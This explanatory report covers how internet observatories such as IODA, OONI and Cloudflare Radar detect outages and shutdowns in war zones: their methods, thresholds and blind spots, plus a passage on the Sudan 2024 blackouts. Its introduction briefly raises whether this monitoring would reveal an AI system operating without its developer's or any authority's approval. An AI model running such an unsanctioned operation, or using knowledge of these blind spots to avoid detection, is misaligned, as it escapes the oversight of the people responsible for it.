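# Watching the internet from outside in war zones and collapsed states: what routing and traffic data show, what they hide, and whether an AI operation would stand out

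## How a country connects to the internet, and who watches from outside

Internet outage monitoring means recording, usually from abroad, whether data can still reach a country's networks. Internet observatories are organisations that do this continuously for many countries and publish the results. Five of them supply most of the public evidence about internet access in wars: IODA, OONI, Cloudflare Radar, NetBlocks and RIPE Atlas. Engineers built these services to study faults and censorship. Journalists and human-rights groups now also use their charts as evidence about conflicts, because people in a city that has lost its connection cannot easily report it.

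A falling line on such a chart has many possible causes, including a ministry's order, the seizure of a data centre, a cable damaged by a ship's anchor, a lack of fuel or a measurement fault. Telling them apart is the main difficulty in Sudan, Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Iran. A newer question is whether the same data would reveal new traffic from an AI operation in such a country, meaning sustained activity by an AI system that neither its developer nor a lawful authority has approved. Both problems depend on how a country connects to the rest of the internet.

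### Networks, addresses and routes

The internet consists of separately run networks whose operators agree to carry one another's traffic. Each network, called an autonomous system (AS), is a set of internet addresses that one operator runs under one routing policy, and it is identified by an AS number. A telephone company usually runs one or several. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted about 77,900 autonomous systems in January 2026. About 66,500 carry traffic only for themselves and their own users. The other 11,400 also sell transit, which means carrying traffic for other networks.

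A device needs an address before it can receive anything. In IPv4, the older of the two numbering systems in use, an address is a string of 32 binary digits. Operators hold addresses in blocks of neighbouring numbers, or prefixes. In a "/24" block, the first 24 digits are the same for every address. The other eight can vary, so the block holds 256 addresses; a /22 holds 1,024. The global routing table contained about 1.05 million IPv4 blocks at the start of 2026, and most were these small sizes. The newer system, IPv6, has far more addresses and separate routes.

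Networks learn how to reach address blocks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). An operator's routers announce to neighbouring networks that they can deliver traffic to a certain block. Each neighbour compares the announced path with those it has already stored, chooses the best, and passes the announcement on with itself as the next step. To retract an announcement, a router sends a withdrawal. Its neighbours search their stored paths for an alternative and pass the withdrawal on if they find none.

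Two archives, RouteViews at the University of Oregon and the Routing Information Service of the European registry RIPE NCC, collect these messages from hundreds of cooperating networks. Researchers call these records routing data. Each network records only the routes visible from its own position, so the archives don't provide a single definitive map. Huston found that the totals differ by around 50,000 routes from one contributing network to another.

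### A message to a phone in Khartoum

Suppose a woman in London uses a messaging app to send a short text to her brother's phone in Khartoum. Her phone sends the text to one of the messaging company's servers, say in Frankfurt, rather than directly to his phone. The server puts the text in a packet, a small unit of data that carries a destination address. That address belongs to her brother's mobile operator, which may well share it among many customers.

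The first router in Frankfurt finds the block that contains the address and forwards the packet to the neighbour listed for that block. The next router does the same. After several such steps, the packet reaches a carrier that sells transit to the Sudanese operator. It then crosses the Red Sea by cable, continues overland to the operator's equipment, and goes out by radio from a tower near the brother. His phone then has to send an acknowledgement, which requires a working path in the other direction.

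If that last tower loses power, the operator's border router, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away, still announces the block. Routing tables in Frankfurt and everywhere else still list a route to it, so the packet travels almost the whole way before it is lost.

An announced route is therefore only an operator's claim that it can deliver packets, and BGP has no step that checks whether they arrive. Packet delivery, which engineers call the forwarding plane, can fail while the route stays announced. Huston describes this happening by accident, when overloaded routers miss a withdrawal and keep advertising "ghost" routes to places that can no longer be reached. A government can also cause it deliberately by leaving every announcement in place and setting the routers at its border to discard the packets, a technique called null routing. Iran did this in 2022 and 2026. *A Multi-Perspective Study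 of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80–88% of the country's address blocks stayed announced during those shutdowns, about the usual share.

### How a country or a town goes dark

An outage is any loss of connectivity, and a shutdown is an outage that a government or an armed group imposes on purpose. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022) sorts shutdowns into eight technical types. War also causes outages through damage that may not have been intended as a shutdown. For an observer abroad, the useful distinction is between what happens to the routes and what happens to the packets.

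| Event | Route announcements | Packet delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Operators withdraw routes | Disappear | Stops |
| A gateway discards packets | Remain | Stops at the border; domestic traffic may continue |
| Operators switch off mobile data | Usually remain | Stops for phones; fixed lines may still work |
| Operators block sites or apps | Remain | Continues, except to the blocked services |
| A cable breaks | Remain if another path exists | Slows, or stops where there is no other path |
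| Power fails | Often remain while core sites have generators | Stops for homes and towers without power |
| Fire or shelling destroys equipment | Depend on whether it hit a tower or a main exchange | Stops in the area that the equipment served |

The methods available to someone depend on what they control. Withdrawing routes suits a government that wants a whole country offline. During a 28-hour shutdown in Gabon in January 2019, about three quarters of the country's address space disappeared from the routing tables. Withdrawing routes works badly for a single district, because routers automatically look for a way around a local gap. Switching off mobile data is more selective. Where most people go online by phone, it takes most of them offline but leaves landlines and voice calls running. Sites and apps can also become unreachable while the network itself still works, for instance when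 an operator tampers with the domain name system, the directory that turns names into addresses.

The authorities can cut the power without the cooperation of a telecoms company, which might be foreign-owned and reluctant. Doing so also gives them an excuse. Björksten points out that an armed group with no authority over the operators has little choice but sabotage.

A power loss can disconnect users while a country's routes remain announced. When two cyclones struck the Pacific state of Vanuatu within days of each other in March 2023, the first cut off many users but left the route announcements untouched, which suggests that operators kept their core equipment running. The second brought down some of the routes as well. APNIC's *IODA* (2024), an account of the observatory, gives this example and adds that IODA's measurements alone cannot determine the cause of an outage.

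That limit matters because the causes are easy to confuse and some people benefit from the confusion. In Malawi in 2019, somebody took an axe to fibre-optic cables while election results were being sent to the electoral commission. In Kenya in 2024, internet providers blamed undersea cables for a disruption during protests that Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) classes as a likely shutdown. In Cameroon in 2025, operators reported a fault at a cable landing station, but activists suspected the government. Undersea cables have nearly 200 faults in an average year, so a cable fault can always be offered as the explanation, and often it is the correct one.

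### Why war zones have few gateways

In 2012 James Cowie, then chief technology officer of the measurement firm Renesys, proposed estimating a country's risk of an internet shutdown by counting the companies there that connect directly to foreign providers. That number is roughly how many phone calls it would take to cut the country off. In Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*, he rated 61 countries, including Syria, Yemen and Myanmar, at severe risk because they had only one or two such companies. Iran was in the next group, countries with fewer than ten.

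His explanation was mostly commercial and legal. Many states license only one or two firms to carry traffic across the border. The license holder is typically the old telephone company, often state-owned, and it loses money when competitors build their own links. Without pressure from a regulator, the market stays closed. When a government opens it, the number of providers can grow substantially. Bangladesh went from two to more than 30, according to UC San Diego's *A quarter of world's Internet users rely on infrastructure at high risk*.

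In *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering*, Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues (2021) scored networks instead of counting them. They used routing data from March 2020 to study 75 countries that depend mainly on paid transit. A network's score is the share of a country's addresses that outside traffic reaches through it, divided by the number of steps between that network and the addresses, and averaged over many vantage points (places on the internet from which someone measures). A network scores 0.5 if it directly supplies half the country, or if it supplies all of it through a single intermediary. They concluded that in 34 countries one network could observe the traffic to more than 40% of the country's addresses. They also gave each country's state-owned networks a combined score, which included the addresses those networks held themselves. Yemen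 scored between 0.90 and 0.97, out of a maximum of 1.

More recent indicators mostly point the same way. The Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Index*, which uses October 2024 data for Yemen, gives the country 25 out of 100, against a world average of 54, and 6 for market competition. Syria scored 31 in the Internet Society's July 2025 data, with 3 for infrastructure but 74 for the diversity of its upstream connections. The diversity score is limited evidence of resilience, because a country can buy capacity from several foreign carriers and still bring all of it in through one company's equipment.

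War tends to make the shortage worse. Shelling destroys links, and few investors will lay a second cable across a front line. Cowie's 2012 view of Afghanistan is a partial counterexample. He thought fragmentation had protected the network because service came in by satellite and from three neighbouring countries, and he called the government in Kabul powerless to switch it off. That judgement no longer holds, since *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (Schneier on Security, 2025) lists Afghanistan first among the blackouts of autumn 2025.

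### Who watches, and why from outside

In peacetime, one would ask the regulator, the operators or the local press about an outage. In a war, one side may control the regulator, or there may be two rival regulators. Operators may stay quiet to protect their staff and licences, and reporters are offline with everyone else. Governments seldom volunteer the information even in peacetime. Schneier on Security listed further shutdowns in Tanzania, Cameroon, Pakistan and Nigeria within a few weeks of the Afghan one, and in all cases but one the authorities neither explained nor acknowledged the shutdown.

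Outside measurement fills part of this gap. IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis) grew out of research on the Egyptian and Libyan blackouts of 2011 and now runs at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It uses routing data, test messages and other signals to publish near-real-time graphs for countries, provinces and individual networks. OONI (Open Observatory of Network Interference) is a non-profit that began in 2012 within the Tor Project, which makes an anonymity network. Volunteers inside a country run OONI's app, which tests whether particular sites and services work, and OONI publishes the results.

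Cloudflare Radar, launched in 2020, publishes how much of Cloudflare's traffic comes from each country and network. Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites. NetBlocks, a London-based monitoring group founded in 2017, posts short alerts with graphs of national connectivity, which news reports often quote. The registry RIPE NCC has run RIPE Atlas since 2010. Volunteers around the world host its small probes, which send test traffic to chosen destinations, and researchers can use them for their own measurements. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues used 33 million path traces from RIPE Atlas.

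Anyone measuring a country's internet must first decide which addresses are in it. Addresses contain no location, so geolocation can only estimate the country or city where each one is in use. IODA, for example, buys its estimates from a commercial provider. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues used a commercial database to assign 95% of their address blocks to countries, and registry records of who received each block for the rest. This works reasonably well for whole countries, since 97% of the networks they examined had at least two thirds of their addresses in a single country.

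The exceptions can mislead badly during a shutdown. If a database places a block of addresses inside the country but its traffic arrives through foreign carriers and never crosses the national gateway, the block stays reachable and looks like a domestic connection that survived. Location estimates for a province or town are less reliable. The Internet Society notes that traffic from mobile networks is harder to place than traffic from fixed lines, and in many poor countries at war most people connect by mobile.

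The historical record is also incomplete. IODA's data from before 2022 are no longer available, and Oracle's Internet Intelligence, once a useful public source on outages, has closed.

Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, compiles the best-known yearly count of internet shutdowns with a coalition of more than 366 groups. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflict was the most common trigger for the third year in a row, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries, 40% of the total. Myanmar had 95 shutdowns of all kinds, Iran had 11, and Sudan, Syria and Yemen had three each.

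Those last figures do not mean that Sudan was better connected than Myanmar, because one entry can cover a township or a nation, and an afternoon or several years. The definition also includes the blocking of messaging platforms, which leaves the network itself reachable. Another tracker, described in Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*, has 916 events for those seven years, or about 130 a year, so a total means little without the tracker's rules for counting. Access Now's count is also not independent of the observatories, since IODA is one of its primary sources, alongside news reports and personal accounts. Where measurements are sparse and nobody can get a report out, the count may miss a shutdown.

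## How each observatory detects an outage

Each observatory picks a quantity it can measure from where it sits, estimates its normal level (the baseline), and looks for falls below that level. IODA mostly counts address blocks, Cloudflare counts requests for web content, and OONI's volunteers record whether particular sites open. Because these quantities differ, one sound measurement can show a disruption that another doesn't. This happened in Senegal in the summer of 2023, when two operators' traffic fell almost to zero on Cloudflare's charts while IODA's counts of routes and responding blocks stayed level.

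### IODA: counting routes

IODA began operating in 2016. It plots each of its measurements as a separate line, which it calls a signal. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) explains how IODA produces the three oldest signals and how far each must fall to trigger an automatic alert.

IODA's *Recent Outages (Last 24 hours)* lists about 500 monitors as sources for the routing signal. These are routers whose operators pass their routing tables to RouteViews and RIPE NCC. Some supply only part of a table, so IODA keeps only monitors that list more than 400,000 IPv4 blocks or 10,000 IPv6 blocks. It treats a block as visible if at least half of the remaining monitors have a route to it, so one monitor with a broken connection cannot make a country appear offline.

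Every five minutes, IODA measures the visible address space in /24 blocks and issues an alert if the total is below 99% of its median over the previous 24 hours. For a country with a median of 1,000 visible blocks, losing 11 triggers an alert. The threshold can be this tight because the number of announced routes hardly changes from day to day. This check misses outages in which operators leave their routes in place but discard the packets.

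### IODA: asking addresses to reply

IODA tests packet delivery by sending pings, small messages that most devices answer automatically. It pings addresses from servers at Georgia Tech, covering about 4.2 million /24 blocks at least once every ten minutes.

One unanswered ping is weak evidence of an outage, since the device may be switched off or the message may have been lost. IODA's way of handling this comes from *Trinocular*, a 2013 paper by Quan, Heidemann and Pradkin on detecting outages with as few pings as possible. Their system uses past surveys to list the addresses in each block that have ever replied, and to estimate how often those addresses reply when the block is working. It then keeps an estimated probability, between 0.01 and 0.99, that the block is up, and updates it after every ping using Bayes' rule.

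Suppose that addresses on a block's list normally answer 80% of pings. If the block is up, a ping goes unanswered with probability 0.2. If the block is down, a ping goes unanswered with probability 0.996. (The missing 0.004 allows for a lone router that still replies although every address behind it is dead.) Say the belief starts at its maximum of 0.99 and the first ping gets no answer. The new belief is the probability that the block is up and silent, divided by the total probability of silence:

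(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.996 × 0.01) = 0.95

Each further silence goes through the same formula, starting from the latest belief.

| Unanswered pings in a row | Belief that the block is up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.03 |

Trinocular labels a block down when the belief is below 0.1 and up when it is above 0.9. As soon as a ping moves the belief towards the middle, Trinocular sends more pings about three seconds apart, so the sequence in the table takes about 15 seconds. A single reply reverses the fall in belief, because a block that is down almost never replies. If the fourth ping had been answered, the belief would have risen from 0.44 to 0.99.

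Blocks whose addresses reply less reliably need more pings. At a normal reply rate of 50%, the same calculation takes ten unanswered pings to get below 0.1. Trinocular stops at 15 pings in a round and marks the block uncertain if it still has no clear answer, which often happens where the reply rate is under 30%. It leaves out blocks with fewer than 15 known addresses or a reply rate under 10%. In July 2012, excluding these blocks and the many that never replied left 3.4 million usable blocks out of 14.5 million with routes.

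Quan and colleagues tested the method by switching four address blocks at their own university off and on at random times while pinging them from Los Angeles, Colorado and Japan. In 488 observations, they detected every outage that lasted at least one full round of pings, which took 11 minutes at the time, and estimated its length to within half a round. Every address in those blocks answered reliably, which makes outages easier to detect, but the researchers report similar precision with reply rates as low as 30%.

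The reply rates come from past surveys, which is a weakness in a war. If half a neighbourhood has fled, or the electricity now runs for six hours a day, the true rate is well below the recorded one. The formula then gives each missing reply too much weight and can mark a working block as down. Quan and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and refreshed their estimates every two months, but a front line can move faster than that.

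IODA counts the blocks that are up in each country and issues an alert when the count falls below 80% of its median over the previous seven days. A country can therefore lose 15% of its responding blocks without an alert. The count also largely misses phones, because most people on mobile devices share public addresses through their operator's equipment (Baltra, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) and an outside ping generally cannot reach an individual handset. When Pakistan's interior ministry shut down mobile networks on election day in February 2024, the count of responding blocks dipped only slightly and IODA issued no alert, according to APNIC.

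Replies can also mislead by continuing during a shutdown. About 3% of the usual response remained during Iran's January 2026 shutdown, which IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* attributes to either a measurement artefact or access left open for approved users.

IODA now also publishes how long replies to its pings take and how many go missing, because the count of live blocks doesn't change when a government slows a network down without cutting it off. The volume of data made storage an obstacle. IODA's *Shining a Light on the Slowdown* reports more than 4.3 billion timing samples a day for Iran alone, which the team has to summarise instead of keeping in full.

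### IODA: listening to unused addresses

A network telescope is a large range of addresses that nobody uses. It still receives a lot of unwanted traffic, because infected computers scan the internet at random, misconfigured programs contact the wrong addresses, and victims of attacks reply to forged addresses. If this traffic stops arriving from a country, the country's computers have probably lost their connection. The telescope needs no cooperation from the country and does not rely on replies to pings, so it covers some networks that ignore them. It can also show that packets are still leaving a network when none can get in.

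IODA takes its telescope data from roughly 500,000 addresses run by Merit Network, a non-profit in Michigan. After filtering out traffic with forged senders, it counts the distinct source addresses from each country every five minutes. The count rises and falls with the working day and is noisy in small countries, so IODA issues an alert only when it falls below 25% of the median for the previous seven days. When Sudan's government ordered a shutdown on 30 June 2022, IODA's reviewers could see the telescope count fall, but only the routing and probing measurements fell far enough to trigger alerts.

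*Chocolatine* (Guillot, Fontugne and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing this fixed threshold with a forecast. The program split ten weeks of counts for a country or network into five two-week stretches and took their median, so that one past outage would not distort the pattern. It then subtracted the reading a week earlier from each reading to remove the daily and weekly rhythm. It fitted a standard time-series model called seasonal ARIMA to what remained, and predicted the next hour along with a range that should contain 99.5% of normal readings.

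Any reading below that range counted as an outage, with a severity of

(forecast − observed count) / (forecast − lower limit).

Suppose the forecast is 1,000 addresses and the lower limit is 800. A count of 700 scores 300/200, or 1.5, and any score over 1 is an outage. IODA's rule, with a median of 1,000, would not trigger until the count fell below 250. During an outage, the program fed its own forecasts back into the model in place of the real counts, so that the outage would not lower later forecasts.

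The method detected 90% of a set of documented outages, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a delay of five minutes. Those results date from 2019 and came from a different telescope. *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)*, a project page from CAIDA, the San Diego research centre that built the system, describes a telescope on a /8 block. That block nominally contains 16.8 million addresses, which makes the telescope more than 30 times the size of Merit's. IODA changed telescopes when it moved to Georgia Tech.

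The telescope signal has been weaker since then. *Gaps in the Record* (Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, 2026), an audit by IODA's own team, found a visible drop in the signal in 96% of the shutdowns IODA recorded between 2018 and 2021, but in only 54% of those from 2022 to 2024. The team suspects that the change of telescope caused the decline, though governments may also have changed their methods. IODA was not yet using seasonal forecasting at the time of Pakistan's 2024 election, and the 2026 audit still lists it as a possible improvement. IODA's published rules still use the fixed thresholds of 99%, 80% and 25%.

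About 40% of national shutdowns recur at intervals of roughly 24 hours, as happens when a government cuts the internet every morning during school exams. A forecasting model trained on last week's data could learn to treat the daily cut as normal.

### From an alert to a recorded outage

IODA scores each suspected outage by the gap between the expected and observed values. If two signals drop together, it multiplies their scores, on the reasoning that two unrelated measurements rarely fail at once. Still, IODA's *Unlocking Connectivity Insights*, a guide to its redesigned dashboard, asks users to treat alerts as a starting point and to study how each plotted line normally behaves.

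People make the final decision about which events enter IODA's list of outages. An event needs a long and clear drop in two signals, or in one signal with confirmation from an outside source. Reviewers also check unrelated countries, because if the same dip appears in, for example, Peru and Mongolia, the fault is probably in IODA's servers. *Internet Shutdown Protocol*, a flow chart from the Internet Intelligence Lab, the Georgia Tech group that runs IODA, adds a round of messages to civil-society groups and other measurement teams before anyone announces a shutdown.

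The timing of an outage can suggest whether it was deliberate. Bischof and colleagues compared 219 government-ordered shutdowns with 714 other outages. Unlike the other outages, the shutdowns tended to begin exactly on the hour, recur at regular intervals, and fall on days of elections, protests or coups. Timing is less useful in a war, where turmoil is constant and an armed group has no reason to wait until the hour to cut service.

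IODA's list has large gaps, and conflict accounts for many of them. Cheek and colleagues found 73 nationwide shutdowns since 2022 that Access Now had recorded and IODA had not. Palestine had 12 of these, Ukraine eight, Myanmar six and Sudan five. In 2021, IODA's list had at least one match for 18 of the 30 countries where Access Now reported a national shutdown. In 2024, it had a match for only seven of 34.

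Part of the explanation is a lack of staff time, since in some cases the alerts fired but nobody recorded the event. But wartime outages can also be too shallow or gradual for software that looks for sudden, large drops. In Ukraine in November 2024, the probing signal fell to about 90% and stayed there for days, never reaching the alert threshold. In one Sudanese case it fell from 90% to 40% over six days. If that decline was even, the signal would have crossed the 80% threshold about two days after the outage began, and an automatic alert would have recorded that as the start. Service also recovered gradually after such events, whereas governments usually restore it all at once after a shutdown.

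### Traffic data: Google, Firefox and Cloudflare Radar

A company with users almost everywhere can detect an outage from a drop in its own visitors. IODA added figures from Google's Transparency Report to its country pages in September 2022. The figures come at half-hour intervals, at least two hours late, and as an index without units, so they are better for confirming an outage than for spotting one. By January 2026, IODA was also using statistics from the Firefox browser, according to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026).

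Cloudflare Radar draws on requests to the websites that Cloudflare serves and on queries to its public domain-name service. It assigns each request to a country and network by the sender's IP address. Its charts compare the current period with the previous one, so a Tuesday evening appears next to the previous Tuesday evening. This accounts for daily and weekly cycles, but a public holiday, or an outage in the earlier week, can make the comparison misleading.

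Radar can show requests or bytes, and the two can diverge. When a connection becomes very slow, people may keep trying to load pages but receive little data, so bytes fall further than requests. A few large downloads can raise bytes without any change in the number of active users. The request data also include technical details, such as the protocol version, that can reveal interference short of an outage. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* reports that the newest version of the web protocol fell from as much as 40% of requests on one mobile network to 5% on 31 December 2025, a week before the shutdown.

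The Senegalese case shows why traffic data are useful. Access Now reported a national shutdown from 31 July 2023. IODA's routing and probing data showed no change, but Google searches peaked 30–40% below the previous days. Cheek and colleagues then examined Radar's data for each network and found that traffic had dropped almost to zero at two operators, Sudatel and Tigo, while the largest, Sonatel, kept running. Sudatel's outage would barely have shown in IODA's data, because IODA was tracking only 10 or 11 live blocks there, compared with about 540 at Sonatel. A count of blocks is a poor measure of how many people have lost service when thousands of mobile customers share a few addresses.

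In Sudan in June 2022, Google and Cloudflare traffic collapsed across the whole country for about two hours a day, while routes and ping replies stayed almost normal. Cheek and colleagues could not determine whether the authorities had cut people off from the internet entirely or blocked many services at once, because both reduce traffic and traffic data cannot distinguish between them.

Cloudflare Radar's request counts also depend on who uses the company's services. Someone who spends the day on a messaging app and a local banking site may generate few requests to Cloudflare. If a popular website moves to a competitor, the traffic Radar records for a small country can drop without an outage. If a government blocks Cloudflare's addresses, Radar can no longer observe a network that is otherwise working. Automated programs send requests too, so the counts don't show how many people are online.

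Cloudflare's Outage Center is a separate list of disruptions that the company's staff have checked by hand. They have no fixed threshold for adding a disruption, and the evidence they consult includes IODA's data.

### OONI: tests from inside

IODA and Cloudflare can detect a drop in internet activity, but someone has to run tests from inside the country to find out what a connected person can open. OONI's volunteers do this with an app that checks lists of websites, messaging services and circumvention tools.

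To test a website, the app looks up the site's address, connects to it, sets up encryption and requests the page, as a browser would. A server elsewhere, on an uncensored connection, requests the same page for comparison. Interference can appear at any step. The lookup may return a false address, the connection may time out or break off when the site's name appears in the encryption request, or a government notice may arrive instead of the page. One failure is weak evidence of interference, since websites also go down or refuse foreign visitors. The evidence is much stronger when the test fails repeatedly on several networks while the comparison server keeps loading the page.

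Slow service is harder to classify than a block because the page still loads eventually. OONI's *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests* used volunteers' results to show that X, WhatsApp, Signal and several other services were slowed after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor in March 2025, while Telegram was blocked. IODA's count of live address blocks could not have shown this, because it contains no information about individual apps.

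Running the tests carries some risk. The app contacts sites the authorities have banned, sometimes including political or sexual material, and anyone monitoring the connection can see this. OONI publishes the results with the country and network. It warns new users about these risks before they begin and lets them choose which tests to run. In a city controlled by an armed group that searches phones at checkpoints, just having the app may be dangerous.

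The method therefore works worst in a total blackout, when volunteers can't upload anything. A lack of results from a town might mean that the internet or the power is out, that volunteers are afraid to run the app, or that nobody there ever had it. OONI's analysts use IODA's signals to help interpret these gaps.

### RIPE Atlas and NetBlocks

A RIPE Atlas probe is plugged into a home or office network and sends test traffic on a schedule to fixed targets, including the root servers at the top of the domain name system. Baltra and colleagues used three years of measurements, taken every five minutes from 12,086 Atlas vantage points. The probes also keep a constant connection to RIPE's controllers. If many probes in one network disconnect at nearly the same time, the network has probably had a problem. A research system named Disco detects outages by searching for these bursts of disconnections.

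A working RIPE Atlas probe can show the path that traffic takes out of the country and the point where it stops, which a ping from outside cannot. But the probes are concentrated in Europe and North America. Where a country has only a handful, a national outage or a tripped fuse could explain the loss of one or two. Researchers who use Atlas in a war zone need to report how many probes were connected that day, and in which networks. RIPE publishes this on its map of probes.

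Of the five observatories, NetBlocks discloses the least about its method. According to notes attached to its reports, it combines scans of a country's address space with web-based probes that record delay, the type of failure and the user's network. A typical alert gives national connectivity as a percentage of ordinary levels. NetBlocks does not release the underlying measurements or the full calculation, so outsiders cannot recompute that percentage or tell how much of it comes from mobile networks.

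One argument for some secrecy is that a published list of vantage points inside a repressive state would help the authorities find the people who host them, or exempt those connections from a shutdown. That does not obviously justify withholding the formula or the choice of baseline. NetBlocks' alerts are useful because they come quickly, but a figure based on them alone has weaker support than one that readers can check against IODA or Radar.

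### APNIC: estimating who serves whom

None of these instruments counts people. To judge how much it matters when a network disappears from the data, researchers often use market-share estimates from APNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. *Geolocation and Starlink* (Huston, 2025) describes the method, which relies on advertising.

APNIC buys about 35 million ad impressions a day through Google. It uses geolocation to assign each viewer to a country and routing data to assign them to a network. It estimates the number of internet users in a country by multiplying the population, from United Nations figures, by the share of people online, usually from the International Telecommunication Union. It then divides those users among the networks in proportion to the impressions each received. In a country with ten million internet users, a network that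 receives 30% of the impressions gets an estimate of three million users.

This assumes that Google spreads the ads evenly across a country's users, and that each person has one provider. Huston calls both assumptions questionable. Many people have both a mobile contract and a home connection, or two SIM cards. Comparisons with known market shares in a few countries suggest an error of up to about 15%, so the three million in the example might be between 2.55 and 3.45 million. Estimates for small networks are much less certain.

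The 15% applies to ordinary conditions. Sanctions and conflict greatly reduced the number of ads Google placed in Russia, leaving too small a sample there. Ships at sea, shared satellite dishes and local bans on advertising can also distort the shares. In September 2025, the method produced an implausible estimate that 59% of Yemen's users were on the satellite provider Starlink.

### Who pays

Much of this work has depended on US government funding. IODA's past funders include the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security and the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that distributes US government money. Comcast and the Internet Society have contributed smaller amounts. In 2024 the Open Technology Fund gave the IODA team $960,840 and the State Department gave $499,442 for tracking censorship in Iran, according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Receive $1M+ to Track Internet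 Outages, Censorship in Iran and Elsewhere*. *Trump's reshuffling US foreign aid endangers internet freedom*, from the German foreign-policy institute DGAP, put the most recent total for State Department and USAID programmes of this kind at around $270 million, more than any other country spent.

That support shrank abruptly in 2025. The Guardian (2026) reported that Internet Freedom, a US programme that distributed $94 million in 2024, had lost many of its staff, and that its main granting office issued no money in 2025. The Open Technology Fund won a lawsuit in December that restored part of its funding. The State Department told The Guardian that it was "reviewing and realigning" foreign assistance. Most of the programme's money went to tools for evading censorship. The newspaper did not specify which projects lost money, and heise online's *US has stopped funding technology against internet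 blockades* says most recipients consider it too risky to admit to US support. IODA's public dashboard was still running in 2026.

Cloudflare pays for Radar itself, and RIPE NCC finances Atlas mainly from its member networks' fees, so neither depends on foreign aid to the same degree. An interruption at any of them would do lasting harm, because missed measurements cannot be made later. IODA was offline from November 2021 until early February 2022 while it moved between universities, and it has no measurements for that period.

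### How far the instruments agree

*Stitching the Internet's Blind Spots* (Künzig, Vollhardt and colleagues, 2026) merged three lists of outages for 2024. Cloudflare's hand-checked list contributed about 9,000 events, counted network by network, and IODA contributed 283,000. ANT, a research project that uses the Trinocular method, contributed 8.3 million because it records every block that goes silent for even one round. Most events appeared in only one list, including 81% of IODA's, 90% of ANT's and 45% of Cloudflare's.

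Even the confirmed share may include coincidences, because Künzig and colleagues counted any two events that overlapped in time in the same network as a match. ANT's list averages about 156 outages per network for the year, and a typical Cloudflare event lasts 14 hours. If ANT's outages were spread evenly, nearly a quarter of Cloudflare's events would overlap with one by chance.

The observatories are not fully independent of one another. IODA and ANT use the same probing technique, and Cloudflare's staff and OONI's analysts both consult IODA. Künzig and colleagues left OONI out of their comparison partly for this reason. So several organisations may confirm a shutdown based on the same set of pings. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from different kinds of measurement, such as a fall in both ping replies and web requests.

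| Instrument | What it measures | Time resolution | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IODA, routing | /24 blocks with a visible route | 5 minutes | Outages that leave routes in place |
| IODA, active probing | /24 blocks that answer pings | 10 minutes | Mobile users; networks that ignore pings |
| IODA, telescope | Addresses sending unsolicited traffic | 5 minutes | Small countries; partial outages |
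| Google data in IODA | Use of Google services | 30 minutes, at least 2 hours late | Cannot separate a block on Google from an outage |
| Cloudflare Radar | Requests and bytes to Cloudflare | 15 minutes to an hour in short-term charts | People and services that do not use Cloudflare |
| OONI | Whether chosen sites and apps work | Whenever a volunteer runs a test | Total blackouts; places without volunteers |
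| RIPE Atlas | Paths, delays and probe disconnections | About 5 minutes for routine tests | Networks with few or no probes |
| NetBlocks | National connectivity as a percentage of normal | Near real time | Outsiders cannot check the calculation |
| APNIC ad data | Each provider's share of users | Daily samples, averaged over about 60 days | Sudden change; uneven ad delivery |

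## Sudan: networks cut by the warring sides, and a satellite provider that kept working

War broke out in Sudan on 15 April 2023 between the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, better known as Hemedti. The telephone companies had their headquarters and main data centres in the capital, Khartoum. By early 2024 the RSF held most of the city, and the army-led government was working from Port Sudan, on the Red Sea. Phones in army territory therefore depended on equipment in buildings the RSF controlled.

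Three companies sell mobile service: Kuwaiti-owned Zain, South Africa's MTN, and Sudani, the mobile arm of the partly state-owned Sudatel. In February 2024 all three went down within a week.

### The afternoon of 2 February 2024

Traffic from MTN and Sudatel disappeared from Cloudflare Radar at 4:15 on a Friday afternoon, local time. Access Now's *#KeepItOn in times of war*, a statement from the following week, gives that time and puts the drop in IODA's data at about 4:30. The two services take readings too infrequently for that gap to mean much. Google searches from Sudan also fell, according to the Internet Society. Three different measures (ping replies, web requests and searches) therefore dropped together.

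The Internet Society put Sudatel's market share at 53% and MTN's at 21%, which would mean that about three quarters of Sudan's internet users lost their provider that afternoon. Freedom House's *Sudan*, a review of internet freedom in the country, cites different shares of the mobile internet market from the Sudanese regulator's 2022 report: Zain 40%, MTN 32% and Sudatel 28%. By those figures, 60% lost their provider. Sudatel may have gained customers after 2022, since Sudani gave away calls and mobile data during the war until January 2024, but it seems unlikely to have nearly doubled its share. Radio Dabanga's *Sudan communications blackout widens amid accusations* reported at the time that nearly two thirds of the population was unreachable.

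The start of Zain's outage is harder to date. Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* says Zain's traffic disappeared on 7 February, while Access Now, also relying on Cloudflare's data, says Zain went offline a few hours before midnight on 6 February. Time zones may explain part of the difference, as Sudan is two hours ahead of UTC. But Zain had already apologised for a network outage on 5 February, and Cloudflare describes that apology as coming several days after the outage started, which contradicts its own date.

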